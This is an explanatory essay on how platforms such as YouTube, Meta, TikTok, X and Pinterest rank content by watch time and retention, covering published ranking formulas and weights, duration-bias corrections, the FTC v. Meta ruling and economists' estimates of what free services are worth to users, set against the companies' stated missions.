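# Engagement metrics as objectives: how optimising for watch time and retention differs from the goals platforms claim

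## Background: what platforms measure and what they say they are for

An engagement metric is a count of what people do on an online service, such as clicks, minutes watched, replies or return visits. On platforms such as YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and Spotify, ranking systems (the software that picks and orders what each person sees) favour items likely to raise these counts. Managers use the same counts to judge whether a product change worked. In public, the companies describe their purpose in other terms, such as joy, human connection or public conversation. Researchers, regulators and the companies disagree about how closely the counts match these purposes.

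### Scarce attention

The economic idea behind engagement metrics is older than the web. In 1971 the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published an essay called "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints extracts, which begin with his neighbours buying a pair of rabbits for their daughter. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Simon argued that information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it. In his best-known line, he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and he concluded that someone has to allocate the available attention.

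Simon also argued that readers bear most of the cost of information, and he urged his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. A $3 paper that takes an hour to read costs $23 to someone who values an hour at $20. By the same accounting, a free video costs viewers the value of the time they spend watching it.

From this Simon concluded that an information system should reduce the time a manager has to spend receiving information. A feed that its designers tune to lengthen visits does the opposite. The comparison is a little unfair, since Simon had office work in mind, where people read in order to get something else done, while a person who watches comedy for an hour may be watching for its own sake. Much of the later dispute is about how much of their time on a platform people are glad to have spent there.

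Economic models of online media now start from the scarcity of attention that Simon described. Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025), in *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, assume that users have a fixed amount of attention, while anyone can copy a digital item at almost no cost. Creators, the people who make content for a platform in return for reach or money, compete for shares of that attention. The shares add up to one, so a creator can gain share only if others lose it.

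### How minutes become revenue

A service that sells advertising earns, on any given day, roughly

revenue = users × minutes per user × adverts per minute × price per advert.

A hypothetical service has a million daily users, who each stay for 30 minutes and see one advert every three minutes. At one cent per advert, it earns $100,000 a day. If the average stay grows to 33 minutes and nothing else changes, it earns $110,000 a day, or $3.65 million more a year. It could earn the same extra money by adding 100,000 users or by showing an eleventh advert in each 30-minute stay, but new users are hard to find once most people with a phone have joined, and extra adverts annoy existing users. Three more minutes per user require some computing and perhaps a payment to creators.

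The formula is too simple in two respects. First, prices depend on supply. If advertisers' budgets stay the same while the number of advert slots grows, each slot sells for less. Second, companies care about their total revenue over months or years. Someone who watches for 60 minutes a day and quits after 100 days watches 6,000 minutes in total, while someone who watches for 40 minutes a day and stays for 200 days watches 8,000. So even a company that cares only about money has some reason not to wear its users out.

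The accounts of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads, follow the formula closely. Meta (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026, advert impressions (single showings of an advert) rose 14% from a year earlier and the average price per advert rose 12%. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 28%, and advertising revenue grew by 27%. The number of people using at least one of the apps each day rose by only 3%, so the average user must have seen about 11% more adverts. Longer visits or denser advertising could explain that increase, and the release does not separate the two. Time spent was growing a few quarters earlier. BitcoinMiningStock's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, a summary of the company's call with investors, reports that time spent rose 5% over the year on Facebook and more than 30% on Instagram video, in a quarter when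 impressions also rose 14%.

Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (MediaPost, *Meta Q3*, 2026). Meta reported 3.64 billion daily users in the same results (Hutchinson, *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*, 2026), so it earned about $17 in advertising revenue per daily user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day.

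YouTube's income is more mixed. Sundar Pichai, who runs YouTube's owner Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in *Q4 earnings call* that the site's 2025 revenue passed $60 billion "across ads and subscriptions". *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) reports $11.2 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 150 million subscribers to YouTube's paid music and video plans. Subscribers on a flat-rate plan pay the same however much they watch, so their viewing time matters to the company mainly as a sign of whether they will renew. This weakens the link between viewing time and revenue but does not remove it.

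### What the platforms count

Watch time is the number of minutes users spend viewing, either for one video or for the whole platform. The industry uses "retention" to mean two different things.

Audience retention, which is what creators usually mean by "retention", is the share of a video's viewers who are still watching at a given moment. If 1,000 people start a ten-minute video and 450 are still watching at the five-minute mark, audience retention at that point is 45%. User retention, which is what executives usually mean, is the share of a platform's users who come back after a day, a week or longer. If 1,000 people install an app on a Monday and 400 open it the following Monday, its one-week user retention is 40%.

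A video can have high audience retention but little total watch time. If 1,000 people watch a one-minute clip and see 90% of it on average, the total watch time is 900 minutes. If the same people see an average of 45% of a ten-minute video, the total is 4,500 minutes. YouTube made a similar point to creators in a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, after it stopped designing its search results and suggestions to drive views. Some creators had shortened their videos to raise their retention rates. The company said this would not help, because it was ranking videos by how much each one added to a viewer's whole session on the site, including whatever the viewer watched next.

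Watch time and user retention can also conflict. A run of videos that keeps someone up until two in the morning increases that day's watch time, but may lead them to delete the app at the weekend. A company that looks only at daily watch time will count that night as a success even if the user then leaves.

A company's working objective is the quantity it actually designs its ranking system and product tests to raise. These tests are mostly A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to one of two versions of a product and compare the results. The working objective may be one metric or a weighted mix of several predicted behaviours. It is distinct from user welfare, which is how well off users are, judged by their considered preferences or by measured well-being.

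### What the platforms say they are for

A stated goal is what a company says publicly that its product is for. YouTube gives its mission as "To give everyone a voice and show them the world". Investors and advertisers hear about the size and habits of the audience. According to the technology blog Jetstream, Alphabet said in its remarks on the first quarter of 2026 that people watched more than 200 million hours of YouTube a day in American living rooms. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that 1.7 billion people had watched videos related to the football World Cup. The advertising trade press follows YouTube's share of American TV time, which Rijo (2026) reports reached a record 15.8% in August 2026, in *YouTube ad revenue gains 9% to $11.2bn, its slowest growth of 2026*.

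Meta's company page gives its mission as "Build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible". Meta also says there that "our business model is ads so our services can be free". The operating figures at the top of its quarterly results are daily users, advert impressions and the average price of an advert. None of these measures connection. A person adds to the impressions whether they spend an evening watching strangers' videos or talking to a sister abroad.

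TikTok told California's attorney general in April 2026 that its mission is "to inspire creativity and bring joy" and that the safety and well-being of its community is its priority (*Terms of Service Report*, 2026). The company's profile in an industry directory for journalists, ONA's *TikTok Inc*, repeats the mission and gives a figure of over a billion people.

In *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, written to a committee of the British House of Commons, Fernández (2026) described X, formerly Twitter, in civic terms, as "serving the public conversation" and as "the internet's global town square". On usage, X's rival Meta reported in October 2026 that its text-based app, Threads, had overtaken X in monthly active users, as Hutchinson notes. In a 2022 post, Twitter denied any tension between its revenue and its mission, writing that they "rely on each other".

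It is normal for a company to tell investors how many people use its product, whatever its mission. These figures don't prove what a ranking system is set to maximise; internal documents that have come out in court are better evidence of that. None of the four missions comes with a unit of measurement, so an engineer choosing between two versions of a feed can look up which one produced more minutes of use, but not which one produced more joy.

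### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. Every large organisation has to use proxies, and they go wrong in familiar ways.

A call centre manager who wants customers' problems solved might count calls completed per hour, because solved problems are hard to count. The count is somewhat useful, since agents who know the product do finish faster. But the agent with the most completed calls may simply have had the easiest callers, and the one with the fewest may have spent forty minutes solving a problem that threatened a customer's business. The count can mislead the manager in this way even if every agent works exactly as they did before it was introduced.

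Now the manager pays a bonus for completed calls. Agents begin to hurry people off the line, or tell them to ring back tomorrow, which turns one call into two. The count rises while fewer customers get help. The measure has become worse because people changed their behaviour to suit it. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

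Both failures can happen on a video site. Suppose viewers spend six minutes on one video and are glad of all six, then spend nine minutes on another and are glad of only four. A system that ranks by watch time will rank the nine-minute video higher, although viewers got less from it. This can happen without any creator exploiting the system, because watch time is an imperfect proxy and ranking by it promotes videos whose watch time overstates their value. Once creators notice which video won, they start making more like it. Zhu and colleagues model this sort of reaction by having creators see how much attention they received after each round and adjust the quality of their work to maximise income net of costs.

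YouTube's history shows that a metric can be a poor proxy for what viewers like, and that creators adjust their videos to whatever it rewards. When YouTube's search results and suggestions rewarded views, the company wrote, they favoured videos that attracted clicks over videos that held viewers' interest. Watch time was a better proxy for whether viewers liked a video, but creators soon adjusted to it too. Some trimmed their videos to raise the retention rate, while others padded theirs because they believed longer videos would collect more watch time. YouTube warned that padding could backfire, since bored viewers leave. A platform can make its proxy more accurate by measuring more carefully, for instance by asking viewers what they thought. Creators' adjustments are harder to prevent, because any measure that decides who gets an audience gives creators a reason to study it.

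The same post gave two reasons for wanting people to watch more: longer viewing "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found", and it brings in more revenue for the site's partners. The debate over engagement includes three competing views of how these reasons fit together. The first is that people give their time to what they value, so time spent is good evidence that a platform is serving them. The second is that behaviour is a misleading guide to what people want on reflection, so even a well-meaning platform will drift away from its users' interests if it follows their behaviour. The third is that companies pursue time spent because it is profitable, and keep pursuing it even when they have reason to believe that it works against their stated goals.

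## How watch time and retention become a ranking

A large platform holds far more videos and posts than its software could examine each time someone opens the app, so its ranking system works in stages. It picks hundreds or thousands of candidates, predicts how the person would react to each, and combines each candidate's predictions into a single ranking score. The feed shows the candidates in order of that score. The company tests changes to the system on live users and keeps the changes that raise the figures it cares about.

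### From candidates to a launch decision

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, as Çelebi noted in *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version* (2026). According to documentation that X (2026) released in May, its "For You" feed draws candidate posts from a store of recent posts by accounts the person follows and from a search across everyone else's posts. The search turns the person's history and each post into lists of numbers and looks for posts whose numbers match.

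Suppose each user and each item had only two numbers, one for cooking and one for football. A user with (0.9, 0.2) and a recipe with (0.8, 0.1) score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The same user and a football match report with (0.1, 0.9) score only 0.27. Real systems use many more numbers and learn them from past behaviour, so the numbers rarely have such clear meanings. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this the standard design and name YouTube's system among those that popularised it.

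Filters remove posts that the person has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts that are too old. A neural network then takes the person's past likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of 15 reactions to each remaining post. They include liking it, replying, pausing on it, following its author, blocking its author and reporting it. X's engineers no longer write rules about which features of a post matter, and leave the network to work that out from past behaviour. The ranking score is a weighted sum:

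ranking score = sum over all reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

Reactions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights. The system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts by strangers. It sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones after a final check for spam and violence.

Small differences in score can matter a lot because people mostly look at the top of a list. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that this would be true even if every prediction were perfect. How people respond to the posts they see then becomes training data for the next round of predictions. Posts that nobody saw collect no reactions, so the data cannot show whether people would have liked them.

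The network supplies the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan of the Knight First Amendment Institute explained that Twitter stored its weights separately from its code because it needed to change them often. Engineers usually run an A/B test of such a change for a few weeks, and managers launch it if the metrics they watch improve.

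The working objective therefore affects the feed in two ways, through the ranking score and through the rule for launching changes. Suppose a score weights likes, survey answers and watch time, but managers approve only changes that raise minutes per user. Each approved change will tend to move the feed towards more minutes, whatever the original formula. Published weights are useful evidence of what a platform pursues, but they leave out the launch rule, which companies rarely publish.

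### Predicting minutes instead of clicks

After YouTube stopped ranking by views in 2012, it needed to predict how long each person would watch each video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the method it was using by then. Clicks are fairly easy to predict because each impression (one showing of a video to one person) either ends in a click or does not. Watch time is harder because it is zero for most impressions and ranges from seconds to hours for the rest. YouTube kept the model it would have used for clicks and changed how much each training example counted.

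That model was a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It works with odds, meaning the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". In YouTube's version an impression without a click counted once, while an impression with a click counted in proportion to the time the person went on to watch. Take N impressions, of which k led to clicks, and let ΣT be the total seconds watched. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that rederives the method, starts from the probability of a "yes" in this reweighted data. Call it q:

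q = ΣT / (ΣT + N − k)

The odds are then

q / (1 − q) = ΣT / (N − k)

The average watch time per impression is ΣT / N, which is close to the odds when k is small. The odds equal the average watch time divided by one minus the click rate. Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, put YouTube's click rate at about 1%, so the odds are about 1% higher than the average watch time. A method for yes-or-no questions therefore gives an estimate in seconds, which YouTube could use to rank videos.

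Three invented videos show what the change does. YouTube shows each of them 1,000 times.

| Video | Length | Clicks | Average viewing per click | Total watch time | Odds | Watch time per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 seconds | 100 | 60 seconds | 6,000 seconds | 6.7 | 6.0 seconds |
| B | 6 minutes | 40 | 300 seconds | 12,000 seconds | 12.5 | 12.0 seconds |
| C | 20 minutes | 40 | 480 seconds | 19,200 seconds | 20.0 | 19.2 seconds |

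Ranking by clicks puts A first, while ranking by watch time puts C first and A last. The odds overstate watch time by 11% for A and 4% for the other two, which is too little to change the order.

Whether C should rank above B is less clear. People who clicked on B watched 83% of it on average, and people who clicked on C watched 40%. The eight minutes they spent on C could mean that it is a good lecture and most people needed only that much of it, or that it has a slow introduction and they gave up waiting.

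*Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023) and *CREAD* (2024) both point out that the 2016 method does not suit feeds in which each video fills the screen and starts by itself. Almost every impression there counts as a viewing, so N − k is small. If 950 of 1,000 impressions count as viewings and they average 20 seconds, the odds are 19,000 / 50 = 380, but people watched an average of 19 seconds per impression.

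Newer systems predict watch time directly. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) does so with a training formula meant for data with few positive cases. The stated purpose is to maximise revenue. Other recent models estimate a range of likely viewing times for each video, according to the review of the field in *DADF* (2026).

### Why long videos do well, and how engineers correct for it

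A video's length affects its watch time regardless of how much people like it. A viewer can't spend more than 90 seconds on video A without replaying it, but even a mildly curious viewer can spend eight minutes on video C. Ranking by raw watch time therefore favours long videos, which engineers call duration bias.

One remedy is to compare videos only with others of similar length. Zhan and colleagues group videos by length and train their model to predict the percentile of a viewing's watch time within its group. Suppose 480 seconds is at the 40th percentile for a 20-minute video, and 300 seconds is at the 80th for a six-minute video. A platform that ranks by percentile will put the shorter video first. If it converts the percentiles back into seconds because it wants to increase watch time, the longer one may well come out ahead again.

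Short videos are also at a disadvantage because they can end before the viewer's interest does. Someone who watches all of a 30-second clip might have stayed for two minutes, but the log records 30 seconds. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) tries to estimate how long the person would have watched if the video had not run out. The problem mostly affects viewings that reached the end, so the share of such viewings gives an idea of its size. Among the study's datasets, the one from the Chinese app WeChat had the largest share.

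Watch time also includes seconds from people who were never interested, because deciding to swipe takes a moment and some people leave a video running. If 60% of viewers are interested in a clip and watch 40 seconds, and the other 40% watch five seconds, the average is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 = 26 seconds, of which two come from people who did not want the clip. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) gives a mathematical limit on how far watch time can differ from real interest. The limit has one part for video length and another for this unwanted watching, so engineers who correct only for length leave the error from unwanted watching.

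Researchers have not settled on a standard correction. *DADF* adds another, which keeps a platform's existing predictor and adjusts its remaining errors according to video length. The methods meant to measure interest still infer it from viewing. They can score B above C, but they use no information about whether viewers thought either video was worth the time.

### Adding up several behaviours

By 2019 YouTube was combining predictions of several viewer behaviours. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, by Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google, treats clicks and watch time as measures of engagement, and likes and dismissals as measures of satisfaction. A neural network predicted each behaviour, and a smaller one estimated how many clicks a video got merely because it was near the top of the list. YouTube then multiplied the weighted predictions together, with weights that engineers tuned by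 hand. Because the predictions were multiplied rather than added, a high prediction for one behaviour could not easily make up for a very low one for another.

TikTok's formula became public in December 2021, when Ben Smith of the *New York Times* reported on an internal document that the company had written for non-technical staff. It gave a simplified version of the score:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

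P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value that TikTok put on the behaviour. Smith did not report these values, which strongly affect the ranking because playtime, unlike a probability, can exceed one. If a second of playtime were worth one point and a like 20, 30 more expected seconds would outweigh a like that was certain to happen. The document described the company's ultimate goal as more daily users, which it pursued through user retention and time spent.

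In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights, according to Narayanan. Facebook had used a similar points system since 2018 but kept it private. Twitter changed the weights soon after the release. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, counted a reply as worth 27 retweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a version in which a reply has a weight of 13.5, equal to 27 likes.

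The company, by then called X, published rewritten code in January 2026. Çelebi reported that researchers called it a redacted version that gave little insight into how the system operated. In May X added a small trained model that outsiders could run. It published the weights on 13 August, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", 2026), and has kept changing them since. The table's August figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post. Its December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model. The 2023 figure for reports comes from *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter post. A dash means these sources give no figure.

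| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply between people who follow each other | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | – | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Time spent on the post | none | 0.004 | – |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

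A post's ranking depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the weights. Suppose that in August a user had an 8% chance of liking post P, a 0.2% chance of replying to it and a 0.05% chance of marking it "not interested". Its score from these terms would be 0.040 + 0.010 − 0.022 = 0.028. Post Q is more argumentative, with a 2% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.1% of "not interested". It scores 0.010 + 0.100 − 0.043 = 0.067 and ranks above P, although the user is four times as likely to like P. But if the chance of "not interested" for Q rises to 0.2%, its score drops to 0.024 and P ranks higher.

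Antipov's headline is misleading for the same reason. If one reader in 5,000 copies a post's link and one in 20 likes it, copying adds 0.004 to the score and liking adds 0.025. According to the agency's post, X's code includes a comment that the weights reflect both how often people take an action and how much X values it.

Ratios are safer to compare than raw weights, since the company can rescale the whole formula. In 2023 a reply counted for 27 likes. By August 2026 an ordinary reply counted for ten, though one between people who follow each other counted for 40. Mick describes the penalty for "not interested" as rising, and its raw weight did rise. But the weight of a like rose faster, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes in August to 79 in December.

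X now gives weight to the time people spend on a post, which is the important change for watch time. Narayanan was glad to find no such term in 2023, since he thought it would favour trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never share. If the new weight applies to seconds, 125 seconds of expected reading count for as much as a like predicted with certainty, even though the weight looks tiny. Mick also found a term for whether someone finishes a video longer than 30 seconds, which would bring a form of audience retention into the score, but X had set that term's weight to zero.

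Outsiders can check some of this. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker outside the company (Slashdot excerpted the interview). In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, and it says such posts get no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is already in force, but outsiders cannot confirm that because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

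### Why return visits need stand-ins

YouTube now says it aims for long-term value, measured by whether people come back and feel that the platform delivered. YouTube director Todd Beaupré added that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that the company doesn't want to assume "that all time is valuable" (PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*). A company with this aim would ideally train its ranking system on return visits, but that is hard to do in practice.

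Return visits give a ranking system little information about which posts to rank higher. A person may see 300 posts in a day and come back the next morning, which gives the system one positive signal for all 300 posts. That signal arrives a day later, or weeks later if the company wants to measure habits, and the person may have come back for a reason unrelated to the posts, such as a friend's message or boredom on a train. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards that arrive after many steps, could in principle handle this, but De Pasquale and colleagues describe its use in recommendation as still largely experimental.

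Small changes in return visits are also hard to detect in A/B tests. Suppose 40% of users come back after a week and a new ranking raises that to 40.04%. By the usual statistical standards, a simple comparison would need about 24 million users in each group to detect the difference reliably. Platforms therefore look for a stand-in, something people do during a visit that predicts whether they will return.

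In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, chose which measures of behaviour to use. They began with people who had used the app on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to identify that 4% from what people did on the day in between, starting with 174 measures of behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored between 0.65 and 0.70, which is good enough to draw up a shortlist but far from reliable for any one person.

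People who see more images also click more, so the researchers divided each person's actions by the number of images they saw and compared the result with that person's recent habits. The most useful finding was that clicks and light browsing across many topics, which had predicted that people would become regular users, predicted after this correction that they would not. Saving images and following a trail from one image to related ones still predicted regular use. If Pinterest had simply counted clicks, it would have rewarded behaviour associated with people not becoming regular users.

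People also typically came back about 2.7 hours sooner after visits of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The researchers note that this is only a correlation. For example, someone planning a wedding will stay longer and return sooner regardless of the ranking.

Pinterest added the shortlisted signals to its ranking score as further terms in the weighted sum. It chose the weights so that immediate engagement stayed level while measures of retention rose. One term rewards images that lead to more saves or downloads later in the same visit. In a test of three to four weeks, a version based on downloads and screenshots raised weekly users by about 0.1% and time spent by 0.10%. Gains of this size are typical of the paper's results, and 0.1% more users is a lot of people on a platform with hundreds of millions of them.

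Another term penalises images that people open and quickly abandon. The first version counted any view under one second as a bad sign for all users. Overall results for the home feed improved, so the change would have passed a short test, but over a longer period less active users became less engaged and returned less often. Pinterest found that a half-second cut-off worked better for them and ran a new test for a month. Time spent rose by 0.35%, visits with no notable activity fell by 0.40%, and return visits did not fall in either group. People also hid and reported fewer images, which is the closest these results come to users' own opinion of the feed.

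## The platforms' case: people stay because the service is worth it

Pinterest treated return visits as a sign that a change to its ranking had worked. Defenders of the large platforms argue that returning also shows people value the service. Someone who opens YouTube every evening for a year has chosen it over television, books and other apps several hundred times. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used this reasoning when he told a jury that time spent is a "proxy" for value, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026).

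Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, objected in *You and the Algorithm* to critics who describe users as "powerless victims" of algorithms. In the longer text that SmartCompany republished, he compared a feed to a dinner for which one partner shops and the other cooks. In his comparison, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the ranking system works with those choices.

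### Alternatives a tap away

People returning to a platform is good evidence of its value only if they could easily have gone elsewhere. Much of the evidence that they can comes from an antitrust case in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of holding a monopoly. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

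The court looked at what people did when they lost an app or were paid to use it less. When India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians' time on Facebook rose by over 60% and their time on Instagram roughly doubled, compared with an estimate of their use without the ban, according to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. Meta also paid 6,000 people $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and the largest share of that time went to YouTube. During TikTok's brief US shutdown in January 2025, the largest share of the freed time went to Facebook, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Key Excerpts*. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that Meta had less than half of total time spent and that its share appeared to be falling.

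Defenders of the platforms can point to Meta's test of Reels, its short videos from accounts that users do not follow. Instagram offered Reels to most users and withheld them from a control group. The court found that people with Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Reels also carried fewer adverts, so the shift cost Meta revenue in the short term. The judge, James Boasberg, described Meta as "giving its customers what they want".

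The rise in time was far larger than the fall in quitting. If 100 of every 1,000 people in the control group quit, about 95 of every 1,000 with Reels did. Many people who would have stayed anyway may have enjoyed the videos, so the extra time was not necessarily worthless. But the fall in quitting supports the platforms' case much less than the 50% figure suggests. Clegg's comparison also fits Reels poorly, because the user no longer does the shopping, except that the system learns from what she watched before.

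The FTC's experts objected that people may switch between apps only because all of them are worse than they would be under real competition. Antitrust lawyers use the term "cellophane fallacy", after a 1956 case about the packaging material, for treating such switching as proof that the substitutes are good. A monopolist raises its price until some customers turn to poor substitutes. *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, replied that the FTC had no benchmark for a competitive market and that the apps cost nothing. The missing benchmark is a real gap, because nobody can observe the Instagram that tougher competition would have produced. The zero price is a weaker argument, since a company can also use its market power to show more adverts or offer a worse feed.

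The alternatives also resemble one another. The court found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube now have "nearly identical main features", and Meta added Reels to keep users from leaving for TikTok. Someone who dislikes feeds that rank by predicted behaviour will find one on all four. Defenders can reply that she could read or go to bed instead. That reply is sound if she makes a new choice each evening, but less convincing if she opens the app out of habit.

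### Actions and answers

Platforms record what every user watches, while few users answer surveys. People also misremember what they watched or give answers that make them look good, a problem that *Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) raises about surveys of media use. The platforms' defenders conclude that behaviour is a better guide than survey answers.

Meta's users say in surveys that they want more posts from friends, but the court wrote that "their actions tell a different story". When Facebook showed some people 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, time spent barely changed in either group. Friends' content now takes up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Meta's staff attributed much of the decline in time spent on friends' content to friends posting less, which meant the ranking system had few of their posts to show.

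The experiment is weaker evidence against the surveys than the court suggested. It shows that friends' posts do not change how long people stay, but people could still enjoy the same half hour more if it included more of those posts. If so, Facebook could have given users what they asked for without reducing the time they spent on it.

Meta also runs surveys on whether people are satisfied with its apps and think that the company cares about them. Scores have fallen over the years without a matching fall in use. The FTC argued that dissatisfied people stayed because they had no alternatives. The court replied that they did, and that the surveys mostly reflected news coverage. Boasberg compared the surveys to judging Exxon Mobil's oil by asking people how they feel about the company. Meta's scores rose when Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they varied widely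 between countries where the apps were identical.

That is a good reason to distrust questions about a company's reputation, but it doesn't apply to questions about a video the person has just watched. YouTube asks some viewers to rate such videos from one to five stars, then trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. It holds back some answers to check the predictions. The predictions largely address the complaint that survey data is sparse, though the model can still learn any bias in the answers.

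### What people ask to be paid

These arguments assume what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. For most goods, the price gives a minimum value, because a person who pays $70 for shoes presumably values them at $70 or more. Free services have no price, so economists estimate their value by offering people money to give them up.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and being paid a set sum, from $1 to $1,000, to give it up for a month. They carried out the choice of one respondent in 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook, so people had a reason to answer honestly. In 2016 the median user wanted $48.49 to give it up for the month. The 2017 figure was $37.76,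 but the margins of error were too wide to establish a fall.

*How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018) used auctions with real payments and found that the average user wanted more than $1,000 to leave Facebook for a year. Twelve times the 2016 monthly median is $582. Part of the gap is probably due to the $1,000 figure being an average, which a few very high demands can pull up.

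These sums are far above zero, and people who spent more time on Facebook asked for more. Both results support the platforms. But the same research also gives a reason to doubt that time spent is a good measure of value across services. Few people spend more time looking at online maps than watching online videos, yet in a larger survey, in which no money changed hands, the median American wanted $3,648 to go without maps for a year, $1,173 to go without video and $322 to go without social media.

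The payments also measure the value of the whole service, while a ranking system mostly affects how much people use it. Suppose someone spends 25 hours a month on Facebook and wants $48 to give it up. The first five hours, spent on family news and a local group, might be worth $60 to her, and the other 20 might leave her $12 worse off. A feed that cut her use to five hours would serve her better, but the $48 figure doesn't show that.

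Habit raises a similar problem, because a person who struggles to put an app down may also ask for a lot of money to quit. Defenders reply that people name their price away from the feed and with real money at stake, so the choice is more considered than one more swipe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that users may be locked in or may not fully appreciate harm to their own health, but point out that the same can be true of anything people buy. This is a fair defence of using the method to supplement national accounts, but it does not help much in deciding whether people overuse feeds, since economists have the same difficulty judging what cigarettes are worth to smokers.

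How much people demand to give up a service also depends on what other people do. In a European laboratory study, students demanded a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook and €6.79 for Instagram. They said in interviews that they used WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and classmates. A student who leaves alone loses her group chats, but she might lose almost nothing if the whole class moved to another app. Part of the €536 is therefore compensation for being the only one to leave, which is why economists have since asked students what they would pay for everyone to leave together.

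Defenders can reply that contact with other people is the benefit, as it is with a telephone. Their case is stronger for video feeds, because the need to stay in touch may explain why people keep an Instagram account but does not explain well why they spend an hour watching strangers' videos. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed based on people's interests instead of their friends, and by early 2025 more than 170 million Americans were using it each month.

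### Correcting the metric

Defenders also point to changes in platforms' metrics. YouTube's 2012 switch to watch time immediately cut views by 20%, a drop the company accepted in order to give viewers more value. YouTube then found that "not all watchtime is equal", because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction".

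The result was a measure called valued watch time, which counts only videos that viewers rate, or that the model predicts they would rate, at four or five stars. It can reverse a ranking, as the earlier example shows. The six-minute video B had 12,000 seconds of watch time and the 20-minute video C had 19,200. If 80% of B's watch time and 40% of C's came from people who would give four or five stars, B would have 9,600 valued seconds and C would have 7,680. YouTube now also looks at whether people come back over the long term.

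With each correction, however, the company also admitted that it had been misreading behaviour. In 2012 it took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, but it would not have needed its later surveys if that were reliably true. Defenders reply that all measurement improves in this way, and that a company interested only in minutes would not have bothered to make the corrections. How convincing that reply is depends on what the company gave up with each change. When views fell by 20%, YouTube gave up little by its own new standard, since it reported that total watch time rose immediately.

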